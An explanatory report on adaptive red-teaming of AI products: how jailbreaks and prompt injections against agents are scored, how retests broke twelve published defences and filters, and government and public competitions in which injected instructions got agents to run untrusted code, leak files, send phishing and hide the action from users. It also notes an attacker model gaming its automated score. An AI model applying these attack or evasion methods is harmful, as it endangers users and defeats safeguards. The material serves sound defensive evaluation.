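# Independent adaptive testing of AI products, and what procurement and liability rules ask of it

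## What adaptive testing is, and why the tester affects the result

Adaptive testing measures how well an AI product resists attack. The tester designs or revises the attacks for that particular product, using what earlier attempts revealed. The usual alternative is a static test set, a fixed list of known attacks that the tester runs unchanged against every product. The two methods can give very different failure rates for the same product, so anyone who buys, insures or regulates AI products based on a published failure rate needs to know which method produced it and who did the testing.

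Such a product is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. A chatbot shows the reply to its user. An agent can also open web pages, read mail, run code or fill in forms. The developer builds the model. A vendor, sometimes the same company, sells a product built on it, and the buyer contracts for that product. The developer adds safeguards around the model: training that makes it refuse some requests, filters on inputs and outputs, account checks, and monitoring.

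### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and how testers score them

A jailbreak is an input from the user that gets the model to do something its developer meant it to refuse. Testers call a jailbreak universal if it works across a whole class of forbidden requests. In prompt injection, an attacker other than the user plants instructions in material that an agent will read on the user's behalf, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls the result agent hijacking.

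*AutoPI* (2026), a study of automated injection attacks, describes injection formally. The model receives a context C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the product's standing instructions, u is the user's message, and d is everything the agent takes in as it works (documents, web pages, tool output and stored memory). The model should follow s and u and treat d as inert data. But all three reach the model as text, and an injection works when a piece of text inside d acts as an instruction.

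The standard score is the attack success rate, the share of attempts or test scenarios in which the attack achieves its stated goal. For agents, a small program usually checks whether the attack succeeded by inspecting what the agent changed or which tools it used. For chatbots, a second language model often acts as judge. According to *AutoPI*, most published rates for prompt injection still come from fixed sets of attacks, which measure resistance only to the attacks they contain, and a real adversary has no reason to use only those.

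### What changes when the attacker learns

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark from the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) compared an attacker's first attempts with its later ones, holding everything else constant. They wrote 21 scenarios in which a model does ordinary office work, such as assessing vendors, reviewing code or drafting replies to support tickets. The attacker controlled one input and tried to cause one forbidden result, which a program checked for. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender. Each pairing played every scenario five times, for a total of 945 contests of up to 15 rounds each. The attacker could see its own earlier attempts, the defender's replies and the checker's feedback, while the defender had no memory of earlier rounds.

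The researchers had saved every contest, so they could score the same records at different cut-off points. The table shows the share of contests the attackers had won by each cut-off.

| Counting up to round | Opus 4.6 defending | GPT-5.4 defending | Gemini 2.5 Pro defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

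A tester who stopped after one round would have reported two of the three models as unbroken. The curve was still rising at round 15, a limit that the researchers chose for reasons of computing cost, so the bottom row is no ceiling either. (In the conference abstract Jain and colleagues gave somewhat higher final figures, 8.3% to 19.0%.)

More rounds also give the attacker more tries, which would raise the success rate even if the attacker learned nothing. Jain and colleagues ran a control for this on three of the scenarios. Attackers who could see the history won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers who had the same 15 attempts but couldn't see the history won 0 of 36. The samples are small, and two of the 13 wins are doubtful because the defender had approved code that the attacker had actually repaired. Even without those two wins, a difference of 11 to 0 is unlikely to be due to chance.

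The result also depended on which model attacked. When Opus 4.6 defended, GPT-5.4 won 2.9% of its contests and a second copy of Opus won 14.3%. Each rate therefore describes the defender and attacker together. All three attackers combined found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one found alone, with three times the effort. Attacker models refuse to try some things, so a human tester may find failures that all three missed.

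Attacks that beat one model often fail against others. When the researchers replayed 62 successful attack sequences, they worked in 67.2% of trials against the model they had originally beaten and in 11.8% against the other two. There were exceptions (sequences that had beaten GPT-5.4 beat Gemini in 26 of 36 trials), but the low average helps explain why testing a system with attacks collected on other systems tends to make it look more secure than it is.

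On newer models the gap can be far wider. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for agents that browse the web, tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks each. The original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks. When the injections were revised in response to the agent, with up to 64 attempts per task, they succeeded on 30.66% to 95.41%. The static figures also ranked the agents in the wrong order. Kimi K2, at 0.59%, looked safer than Claude Sonnet 5, at 2.05%, but under adaptive attack Kimi K2 failed on 95.41% of tasks and Sonnet 5 on 30.66%, the lowest rate of the seven. Attacks also succeeded more often when other researchers retested twelve published defences, and in a US government test new attacks raised the rate against one agent from 11% to 81%.

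### What repetition does by itself

Even an attacker who learns nothing gains by trying again. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts in a row all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and 98% after 392. A vendor who reports 1% and a tester who reports 63% may have measured the same weakness with different attempt budgets. An attempt budget is the number of tries, the hours or the computing that the attacker is allowed to use.

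The formula assumes that attempts are independent and have the same odds of success, but neither is true in real tests. If one forbidden request in a hundred always gets through and the other 99 never do, the average success rate is 1%, and it stays at 1% however long the attacker keeps trying. The *BrowseSafe++* figures look like a milder case. If every task had Sonnet 5's first-try rate of 2.05%, repetition alone would have broken 73% of tasks within 64 attempts, well above the adaptive attack's actual rate. Presumably the early successes were concentrated in a few vulnerable tasks. For Kimi K2, the same calculation gives 32%, against an observed 95.41%. Since uneven odds can only lower the success rate from repetition, the attacker's revisions must have produced much of that result.

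Adapting does not always help an attacker. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on safeguards for Google's models, describes an attacker model that had ten turns and a record of its earlier ones. It did worse than the formula above predicts for ten independent repetitions of its first turn, and the researchers dropped the extra turns. Improving the attacker's instructions between runs did help, raising its single-turn success rate from 20% to 26%. Readers can therefore conclude little from the word "adaptive" in a test report unless they know how well the attacker uses what it learns.

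### Why two published rates seldom compare

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026, from the NeurIPS 2025 conference) sets two conditions for concluding from a difference in attack success rates that one system is safer than another. Both rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and each must validly measure its own quantity. Five things commonly prevent a valid comparison: the unit counted, the attempt budget, the definition of success, the version of the product, and whether its safeguards were on.

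An attack success rate is usually the share of goals achieved, not the share of attempts that succeed, and a goal counts as achieved if any one of many attempts gets through. In one published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, a new jailbreak method scored 89% and an older one 31% on the same model, but the new method had 392 tries at each request and the older one had a single try. They also put requests with no jailbreak to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success.

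How a tester defines success can change the measured success rate more than the choice of attack does. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models, which anyone can download. One attack, based on translation, succeeded on 96.0% of requests when a program counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success. When a language model judged whether the replies gave a specific and convincing answer, the rate was 2.7%. In 31 of 50 replies from one of the tested models, the model had only translated the request back into English.

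A judge with respectable accuracy can still manufacture a difference. If α is the true success rate, the measured rate will on average be

(share of real successes the judge catches) × α + (share of harmless replies it wrongly flags) × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that testers should report a judge's errors separately for each system, because a judge with the same overall accuracy on two systems can still produce different failure rates for them. In their example, both systems fail half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. On one system, it catches 76% of failures and wrongly flags 16% of harmless replies, so the measured failure rate is 46%. On the other, it catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 30% of harmless replies, so the measured rate is 60%. The test requests also need checking. Of ten "political" requests in one benchmark, the researchers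 found one clear breach of OpenAI's usage policy, seven borderline cases and two harmless ones.

A model's name is not enough to identify the product that was tested. In a competition that Jain and colleagues ran alongside their benchmark, teams wrapped the same model in their own defensive software, and the attack success rate varied by 26.5 percentage points between teams. On three scenarios, the rate fell from 57.4% to 31.5% when the defender could remember earlier rounds. Providers also change models and default settings over time, so a result from last quarter may describe a product that is no longer sold. Testers often want the filters turned off so they can see how the underlying model behaves, but the resulting rate is a poor guide to the product as sold. Testing with the filters on gives little information about what happens once someone gets past them.

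OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists most of the details a reader would need: the system tested, its tools and surrounding software, the methods, the resources available, and the checks on validity. The list comes from OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).

### What the tester can see

The result also depends on how much access the developer gives the tester. With black-box access, the tester sends inputs and sees outputs, much as a customer does. With grey-box access, the tester also sees some of the model's internal signals, or works with safeguards that the developer has explained or switched off. With white-box access, the tester can inspect the weights, which are the numbers set during training, and the model's internal states as it works. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier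 AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that black-box sampling can never cover every possible input, so the result depends partly on the tester's technique. Deeper access gives more reliable results but increases the risk of leaking trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. The time allowed for testing matters too. They report that outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

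Writers use the three labels differently enough to cause trouble in a contract. Charnock and colleagues count a test with the filters switched off as black-box, since the tester still sees only outputs. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which deals with investigations after an incident, uses "grey-box" for a party that has the logs, the standing instructions and the record of an agent's actions, but not the weights. Its standard example is a business that deploys another company's model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers things like training data, source code and internal documentation. A clause that promises a tester only "grey-box access" therefore doesn't specify what the tester will have access to.

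### Four questions about independence

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, define independent evaluation as one in which evaluators can use their own judgement on methods and interpretation, and communicate what they find, without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the infrastructure. They add that evaluators must be able to run and repeat the tests, and to keep going over time. For any single test, much of this comes down to four questions, which can have four different answers:

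- Who chooses the tester?
- Who pays?
- Who chooses the attacks?
- Who decides on publication?

Today the developer commonly chooses the tester. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes inviting outside experts, and *Frontier AI Auditing* describes outside access as being at the developer's discretion. If, as in the ICML benchmark, one competent attacker wins 2.9% of contests against a model and another wins 14.3%, a developer can lower its published rate of successful attacks through the choice of tester alone, even if everyone behaves honestly.

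A commentary in Tech Policy Press notes that philanthropy has filled part of the funding gap but is unpredictable, and proposes that developers pay into a common fund. How much payment biases results in this field is unknown. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats financial conflicts of interest as manageable through disclosure and recusal, but calls for research into when and how evaluators are influenced.

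A third party can do honest work without choosing the attacks, so it is easy to overlook who chooses them. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, separates confirmatory assessments, which examine how the developer ran its own tests, from robustness assessments, in which outsiders apply different methods. Only robustness assessments allow testers to use their own adaptive attacks. Confirmatory assessments can catch errors and overstatement, but they still rely on the developer's own tests. Rumman Chowdhury, head of the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, criticised this arrangement at a workshop reported by Stanford HAI, saying that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". A tester that chooses the attacks may still not control the test. Adan and colleagues recount that in a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents, Kenya's AI Safety Institute built new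 tasks on fraud and phishing, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing. There is no record of Kenya running the models itself.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* treats maximum transparency as the default for publication. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, notes in its summary of that guidance that evaluators may still withhold sensitive details, including what they have learned about jailbreaks. That exception is reasonable, because anyone could use a working attack once it was published. But a tester can publish the success rate, the number of attempts allowed and the state of the safeguards without revealing the attack. If an agreement lets the developer decide what counts as sensitive, the developer may also control whether those details are published.

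## Twelve published defences, retested by other researchers

Most published defences come with a success rate for attacks, so developers' figures are easy to compare with outsiders'. A defence here means a single technique for stopping jailbreaks or prompt injections, such as a filter or a way of training the model. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues designed attacks against each of twelve defences. The developers of most of the twelve had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. The study appeared in October 2025 and is on the programme of USENIX Security 2026.

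### The defences and the attacks

Three of the defences change only the text the model receives. Spotlighting marks untrusted material so that the model can recognise it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that material, and RPO adds wording that its developers tuned to counter jailbreaks. Another three retrain the model. Circuit Breakers is meant to stop it producing harmful answers, while StruQ and Meta SecAlign are meant to make it ignore instructions that appear in data.

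Four more are filters, separate models meant to detect attacks: Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor. The remaining two depend on a secret. Data Sentinel gives a model the suspect text and a secret word to repeat, and flags the text if the model doesn't repeat the word. MELON runs the agent a second time with a dummy request in place of the user's, and flags an injection if the agent takes the same action in both runs.

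The attacks came from four families, three automated and one human. Gradient methods use a model's internal numbers to choose changes to a text, reinforcement learning trains an attacker model by trial and error, and search methods have a language model rewrite its more promising attempts. The study covers three levels of access: the whole model, its outputs with the probabilities behind them, and its outputs alone. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues ran only the attacks they thought most likely to work. They set no limit on computing in principle, but in practice the search stopped after 800 attempts per scenario.

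The human attacks came from an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants attacked agents in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles simulated email, travel bookings and workplace chat. They could watch the agent reason and act but were not told whether a defence was present.

The researchers checked every success by hand because automatic scoring had proved easy to exploit. In the StruQ tests, for example, the attacker model learned to raise its score in a way largely unrelated to beating the defence.

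### The rates before and after

| Type of defence | Rate on static attacks | Rate in the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: as low as 1% | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: above 95%; RPO: 96% to 98% |
| Training | Meta SecAlign: 2% | Meta SecAlign: 96%; Circuit Breakers: 100%; StruQ: every case tested |
| Filtering | PIGuard: 0%; Protect AI: 15%; PromptGuard: 26%; Model Armor: 28% | PIGuard: 71%; Protect AI: 90%; PromptGuard: 94%; Model Armor: 90% |
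| Secret-based | MELON: 0%; Data Sentinel: almost no missed attacks | MELON: 89%; Data Sentinel: attacker's task done with over 80% accuracy |

The static figures for the filters and MELON come from the researchers' own runs of AgentDojo's standard attack, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent. Each rate on this benchmark is the share of 80 scenarios in which the attack worked.

The prompting row gives the defences' best results on static attacks and nearly their worst on adaptive ones, and part of the difference is due to the underlying model. When Spotlighting protected Gemini 2.5 Pro, the standard static attack succeeded in 28% of scenarios, compared with 30% without a defence. When it protected GPT-5 Mini, the static attack succeeded in 0% of scenarios and the adaptive attack in 47%, well short of 95%. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they did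 not show it.

As a group, people did better than the automated search. On 29 scenarios that both tried, the search broke 69% within 800 attempts, while at least one contestant broke each of the 29. This compares one run of a program with up to several hundred people. Three individuals tried all 29 scenarios. The best broke 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

In the competition, between 0.0% and 2.4% of entries beat MELON, depending on the model, but contestants beat it at least once in every scenario. The scenario result is more useful to a buyer whose agent will read thousands of untrusted documents.

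### Filters that companies distribute

The four filters are the closest of the twelve defences to what a company would buy. Protect AI, a security firm, offers its filter for download, as Meta does with PromptGuard. Google sells Model Armor as a cloud service, and it was the only filter whose workings were proprietary. Academic researchers developed PIGuard. Meta SecAlign, one of the trained defences, is also downloadable and is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 model.

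Nasr and colleagues tested each filter with several models. They also measured how many of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks the agent could still complete when nobody was attacking it.

| Filter | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive attack | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Protect AI | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 94% | 75% | 72% |
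| Model Armor | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 71% | 49% | 39% |

The static rate for GPT-5 Mini was 0% in every row, including the one with no filter. A vendor selling a filter for that model could have run the standard test and truthfully reported that no attack got through, but the result would not have shown whether the filter worked.

Some filters reduced the success of adaptive attacks. Model Armor brought GPT-5 Mini's rate down from 75% to 56%, and PIGuard brought it down to 49%, but PromptGuard left it unchanged. (Protect AI's 81% covers a slightly different set of attacks, because the filter blanked out material that some attacks needed and the researchers dropped those from its score. The higher figure therefore doesn't mean that the filter made things worse.) Filters also made attacks take more attempts. In the Gemini scenarios that the search broke, the median rose from 13 attempts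 with no filter to between 21 and 46 with one. That might put off someone pasting in known attacks by hand, but it is little obstacle to a program.

The last column shows that the agent finished about half as many ordinary tasks with Protect AI's detector or PIGuard switched on as it did without them. A vendor could probably tune the filter to interfere less, but Nasr and colleagues doubt that its modest protection would remain after tuning. They advise treating filters only as an inexpensive barrier to unsophisticated attacks.

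An earlier study, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025), had reported a similar result for Protect AI's detector. The detector flagged 61% of the original attacks. When the researchers designed attacks specifically against it, it flagged 1% of them in tests with one agent and 10% with another.

### What adapting adds

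Zhan and colleagues tested eight defences for AI agents, including filters, warnings in the prompt and retraining. Their adaptive attacks succeeded against each one more than half the time. The agents ran on two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B, and the attacker could inspect both the model and the defence. Few attackers of a commercial product have that much access. The researchers also tested each defence alone, so their figures don't cover products that combine several.

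The study includes a comparison that *The Attacker Moves Second* lacks. Some of its attacks came from heavy optimisation without regard to the defence, and others from a process designed around it. One of the eight defences rewords incoming text before the agent reads it. Against the Llama agent with this defence, the first kind of attack succeeded in 8% of cases and the second in 54%. With a filter that looks for unnatural text, the rates were 22% and 61%. A computer did most of the work for both kinds of attack, so most of the gap must come from designing the attack around the defence.

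A separate group has also retested two of the twelve defences. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a NeurIPS workshop paper, they gave AI coding assistants the source code of Data Sentinel, MELON and a third defence called DRIFT. The assistants worked out the hidden prompts and assumptions and wrote attacks tailored to them, which raised attack success rates by up to 50–60%. This is a problem for the two secret-based defences, which depend on the attacker not knowing such details.

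### Why the first figures were low

Developers had mostly tested their defences in one of two ways. Some reused published lists of attacks. These lists are short, and developers often train a defence on similar examples, so a low attack success rate may show only that the defence works against familiar attacks. Others ran a general-purpose automated attack with modest computing power and no knowledge of the defence. Such an attack may fail simply because it is weak.

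The Data Sentinel paper had gone further by testing its defence against attacks it described as adaptive, and it reported almost no missed attacks. In the retest, an attacker still got past the defence, doing poorly at first and improving sharply after a few rounds of interaction.

Researchers had made the same mistake years before with image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. Tiny changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it, and in the 2010s many groups published defences against this. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten methods of detecting altered pictures. A year later, with Anish Athalye, they explained why so many defences had looked strong. The usual attack follows a gradient, a signal showing which changes to the picture bring the classifier closer to an error. Several defences had obscured that signal without removing the errors, so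 the attack failed and the developers mistook its failure for robustness.

By 2020 adaptive testing was the accepted standard in that field, and many developers said they had done it. Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues then broke thirteen more published defences. Because well-known kinds of attack were enough, they concluded that the fault was in how developers had tested. Carlini and Tramèr also helped retest the twelve language-model defences.

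The earlier field had one partial success, which was to train a classifier on new attacks generated against it throughout training. This gave real resistance to the kinds of attack used, whereas training on a fixed collection of attacks did not. Nasr and colleagues see the same pattern in language models, where defences trained on fixed sets of attacks failed when retested.

### How far the result reaches

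A successful attack shows only that someone with the tester's resources can beat that defence on that model. This is enough to refute a claim that attacks almost never work, but it doesn't measure how often real attackers would succeed. Several features of the study also push its figures up.

The static attack got one try at each scenario, while the search got up to 800. The benchmark by Jain and colleagues showed that learning matters more than repetition in at least some settings, but the retest has no control that separates the two. The search also received the filter's verdict and confidence score after each attempt. An outsider can get the same feedback by downloading Protect AI's detector or PromptGuard and testing attacks on their own computer. Doing this with Model Armor would require an account with Google, which could notice the attempts.

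Nasr and colleagues warn against using their numbers to rank the defences. They used different attacks and benchmarks for different defences, so PIGuard's 71% could reflect a better filter or a less suitable attack. Their search attack scored only 40% and 35% when it was rerun in *Learning to Inject* (2026) under another group's protocol, so even the same named method can give different rates when different researchers run it.

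The researchers left out systems in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted material, because the attack would have been certain to fail in most of their scenarios. One such system is CaMeL, which five of the fourteen researchers had helped to design. Their reason is sound, and they add that such systems suit only a limited range of tasks. But the twelve defences tested were therefore ones that attackers had some chance of beating, so the results do not show that every defence can be beaten.

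The team was independent in some respects but not others. It chose the defences, the attacks and what to publish, and it had no stake in the outcome for most of the twelve. But nine of its fourteen members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Nasr, listed with OpenAI on the paper, appears with Anthropic on a workshop programme from Stanford (2026). Google's staff were also testing Google's own Model Armor, one researcher had co-written StruQ, and another had written the guide to Prompt Sandwiching that the study cites. All three of those defences did badly, so favouritism is hard to see in the results.

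### Defences published since

Some newer work meets the standard that Nasr and colleagues asked for, at least in design. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trained a new attacker against each model, with and without the defence. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) used six adaptive attacks, three of which also involved training an attacker for each pairing of model and defence. On Llama 3.1 8B, every type of defence it compared did worse against adaptive attacks than against static ones.

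Other developers still claim resistance to static attacks only. *RAISED* (2026) argues that an adaptive attacker has an extra capability, so testing against one answers a separate question. That is reasonable as long as the claim is limited to static attacks, as it is here. The researchers did try an adaptive attack, but for most combinations of model and defence the attacker never scored above zero, so it had no signal to learn from. They declined to count this as evidence of robustness, although developers of image classifiers had done so when attacks lost their signal.

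The same weakness has turned up in defences against malicious fine-tuning, where someone retrains a model to remove its refusals. *One Step to the Side* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 15 such defences and found that developers had mostly tested them against fixed attacks that were not adapted to the defence.

The defences that have held up best so far apply fixed rules outside the model instead of relying on a model to recognise an attack. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker tried to extract secrets from nine set-ups in more than 20,000 attacks. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. The only defence that held was ordinary program code that checked each reply before the user saw it, which let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. This result may not carry over to agents, because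 checking replies for a known secret is easier than deciding whether an agent should send a particular email. Narisetty (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested controls for agents that also sit outside the model and follow fixed rules. The results are consistent with such controls being harder to beat, but Narisetty does not treat this as established.

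Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) that static attacks, which reuse old material, had largely stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. They built a stronger attacker, a group of AI agents that share notes, and it still succeeded, including against Google's own Gemini models. Stronger attacker models succeeded more often against every target. The test was limited because the attacker only had to trigger a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, and because the Gemini models ran without the outside protections that Google normally adds.

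Kurakin and colleagues report that most researchers keep their adaptive attackers private for fear of misuse, which makes such tests hard to repeat. The only one they could obtain and rerun, a tool called Siren, rarely succeeded even against the previous generation of models. A buyer who used Siren would get a low attack success rate and could truthfully call the test adaptive, even though the attacker was weak.

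## Prompt injection tests of AI agents by governments, the public and developers

Buyers usually get these defences inside an agent, together with a model and other safeguards, so tests of whole agents are more useful to them. Government institutes, competitors for prize money and developers have all published such tests. Their figures for the same model can differ more than tenfold, often because the testers counted different things or allowed the attacker a different number of tries.

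### A government test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

In January 2025, the US institute now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published a prompt injection test it had run with UK AISI. They tested an agent running on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had released three months earlier. The model is long out of date, but the test is still useful because it measured the effect of better attacks separately from the effect of more attempts.

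The testers used AgentDojo, the benchmark that Nasr and colleagues later used in their retest. Researchers at ETH Zurich built it to simulate four settings: an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack, and a bank. Each scenario pairs an ordinary user request with an injected malicious task, and the attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been among the most resistant models in AgentDojo's own results.

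CAISI's staff spent several days repairing faulty scenarios and adding more serious malicious tasks. One was to download and run a program from an untrusted address, which would let an attacker run any code on the user's computer. Others were to send out the user's files in bulk and to email a phishing link to everyone the user was due to meet. The testers often got the agent to do each of these new tasks.

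The two institutes then built new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random sample of user requests from the office workspace and measured them on other requests they had set aside, so an attack could not score well just by fitting the examples its designers worked on. The strongest attack already in AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also succeeded in the travel, Slack and banking settings, so a real attacker may not need to know much about where an agent is working.

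AgentDojo counts a single try at each scenario, so repeated attempts don't explain the rise. The institutes' attackers had time to prepare against this model.

### Why 25 tries did not break everything

To measure repetition, CAISI took five malicious tasks:

- sending a harmless email to an untrusted address
- downloading and running a malicious script
- passing on a two-factor login code
- sending a personalised phishing email to each person the user was meeting that day
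- emailing out the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and sending a ransom demand.

The attacks' average success rate was 57% on a single try and 80% when the testers tried each attack 25 times.

The attack failed on all 25 tries in a fifth of the cases. If it had a 57% chance of success on each try in every case, the chance of at least one success in 25 tries would be 1 − 0.43^25, which is within a billionth of 100%. To have even a 50% chance of resisting all 25 tries, a case must have an attack success rate below about 3% per try. The 57% average therefore combined cases in which the attack usually worked with a good number in which it almost never did. The testers repeated the attacks without revising them, so an attacker who learned from each failure might still have succeeded in the resistant cases.

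An average also doesn't show how much damage each task would do. The malicious script had a high success rate and could give an attacker a foothold for many other attacks. The file theft rarely worked but would be very damaging when it did. CAISI therefore recommends looking at each task's rate as well as the average. Buyers can apply this easily, since an agent that can't run programs isn't exposed to the script, regardless of the average.

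### A public competition against 13 models

Gray Swan, an AI security company, opened a much larger test to the public. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (March 2026), Dziemian, Lin and colleagues report that 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 prompt injection attempts on 13 models. Of these, 8,648 succeeded.

The organisers wrote 41 scenarios. In 18 the agent used tools such as email or shopping software, in 15 it worked on code, and in 8 it operated a computer screen with a mouse and keyboard. The reported success rates leave out four scenarios from a trial round. Contestants chose freely among models and scenarios, but random labels hid the models' names.

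For an attack to count as successful, the agent usually had to take the harmful action and give the user no sign in its final reply that anything was wrong. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the reply. The second condition matters because most users read only the final reply.

Every model failed some of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, 8.5% of about 19,600. Contestants beat Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For every model, successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that contestants were running out of attacks that worked.

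Several features of the competition pushed the rates up. Contestants saw the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause, whereas a real attacker would have to find out or guess. Some vendors put filters in front of their models by default, and the organisers asked them to switch these off, so the results describe the models rather than the products as sold. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to a single message.

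That holds for the attacker's knowledge, but other features lowered the rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but an attempt counted as a success only if the action was also hidden. This requirement cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate by nearly half and the rates of the most resistant models by more than half. Contestants could also try an attack without submitting it for judging, and attempts they never submitted counted as failures. Successes made up 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. The attempts also came from everyone who entered, including beginners.

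Success rates also varied with the kind of work. Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on agents using tools, 3.1% on agents operating a screen and 2.5% on coding agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst when operating a screen, at 16.2%. More capable models weren't reliably safer. The researchers found only a weak link between a model's score on a hard science test and its resistance to attack, and with so few models that link could easily be due to chance.

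### Which attacks worked on other models

After the competition, the researchers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. An attack's success on other models depended heavily on which model it had first worked on. Of the 44 rerun attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% succeeded on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

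Jain and colleagues had found that, on average, attacks rarely transfer between models. The competition suggests that attacks that beat a resistant model often do work on weaker ones, but that the reverse is rare. A tester who reuses old attacks will therefore overstate a strong model's resistance most when those attacks come from weaker models.

Some attacks worked across many scenarios and models. One contestant wrote a family of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A company could hire ten competent testers and still miss these attacks. Because models share such weaknesses, Dziemian and colleagues argue for restricting what agents can do and keeping untrusted material away from their decisions, instead of relying only on training.

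Contestants could see what worked on one model and try it on the next, which may have inflated the transfer rates. The rates are also less reliable because the researchers ran each attack only once per model, and some attacks failed when repeated on the model they had originally worked on.

### The developers' part in the competition

The attacks in the competition were independent, but AI developers helped organise it. UK AISI and several developers sponsored it. Anthropic proposed it and made suggestions on its design and on the paper. Meta helped develop the scenarios, and OpenAI commented on the paper. Staff of all three companies, and of UK AISI and CAISI, are among the paper's authors. Gray Swan ran the competition, built the benchmark from its results and wrote the paper.

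Anthropic's models then came out best, but there are good reasons to doubt that Anthropic's involvement produced the result. Contestants didn't know which model they were attacking, and about the same number of people attacked most of the models. Grok 4 also did fairly well when the researchers reran the attacks, although nobody from its developer, xAI, is among the authors. Still, a developer that helps choose scenarios and settings can affect a ranking without interfering with the attacks. The organisers turned off most models' "thinking", the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, and couldn't test every model both with and without it.

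The two government institutes provide a partial check. They commented on the scoring and the scenarios, and they receive all the competition data, while each developer receives only the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones. CAISI says in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that it also contributed to the method of analysis and will use the data to improve its own tests. Outside researchers can download the test environment and 95 of the attacks, all of which succeeded against Qwen but not against any closed model. They can run new attacks of their own, but they can't download most of the attacks used to calculate the published rates.

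### What developers publish about their own models

Developers report their test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's are the most detailed on prompt injection. For Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, Anthropic hired professional red-teamers to attack an agent that used a web browser. The test had 129 simulated web environments with 10 attempts in each. Without added safeguards and with thinking on, 31.5% of attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 62.8% of the environments. With safeguards, the rates fell to 0.5% of attempts and 3.9% of environments.

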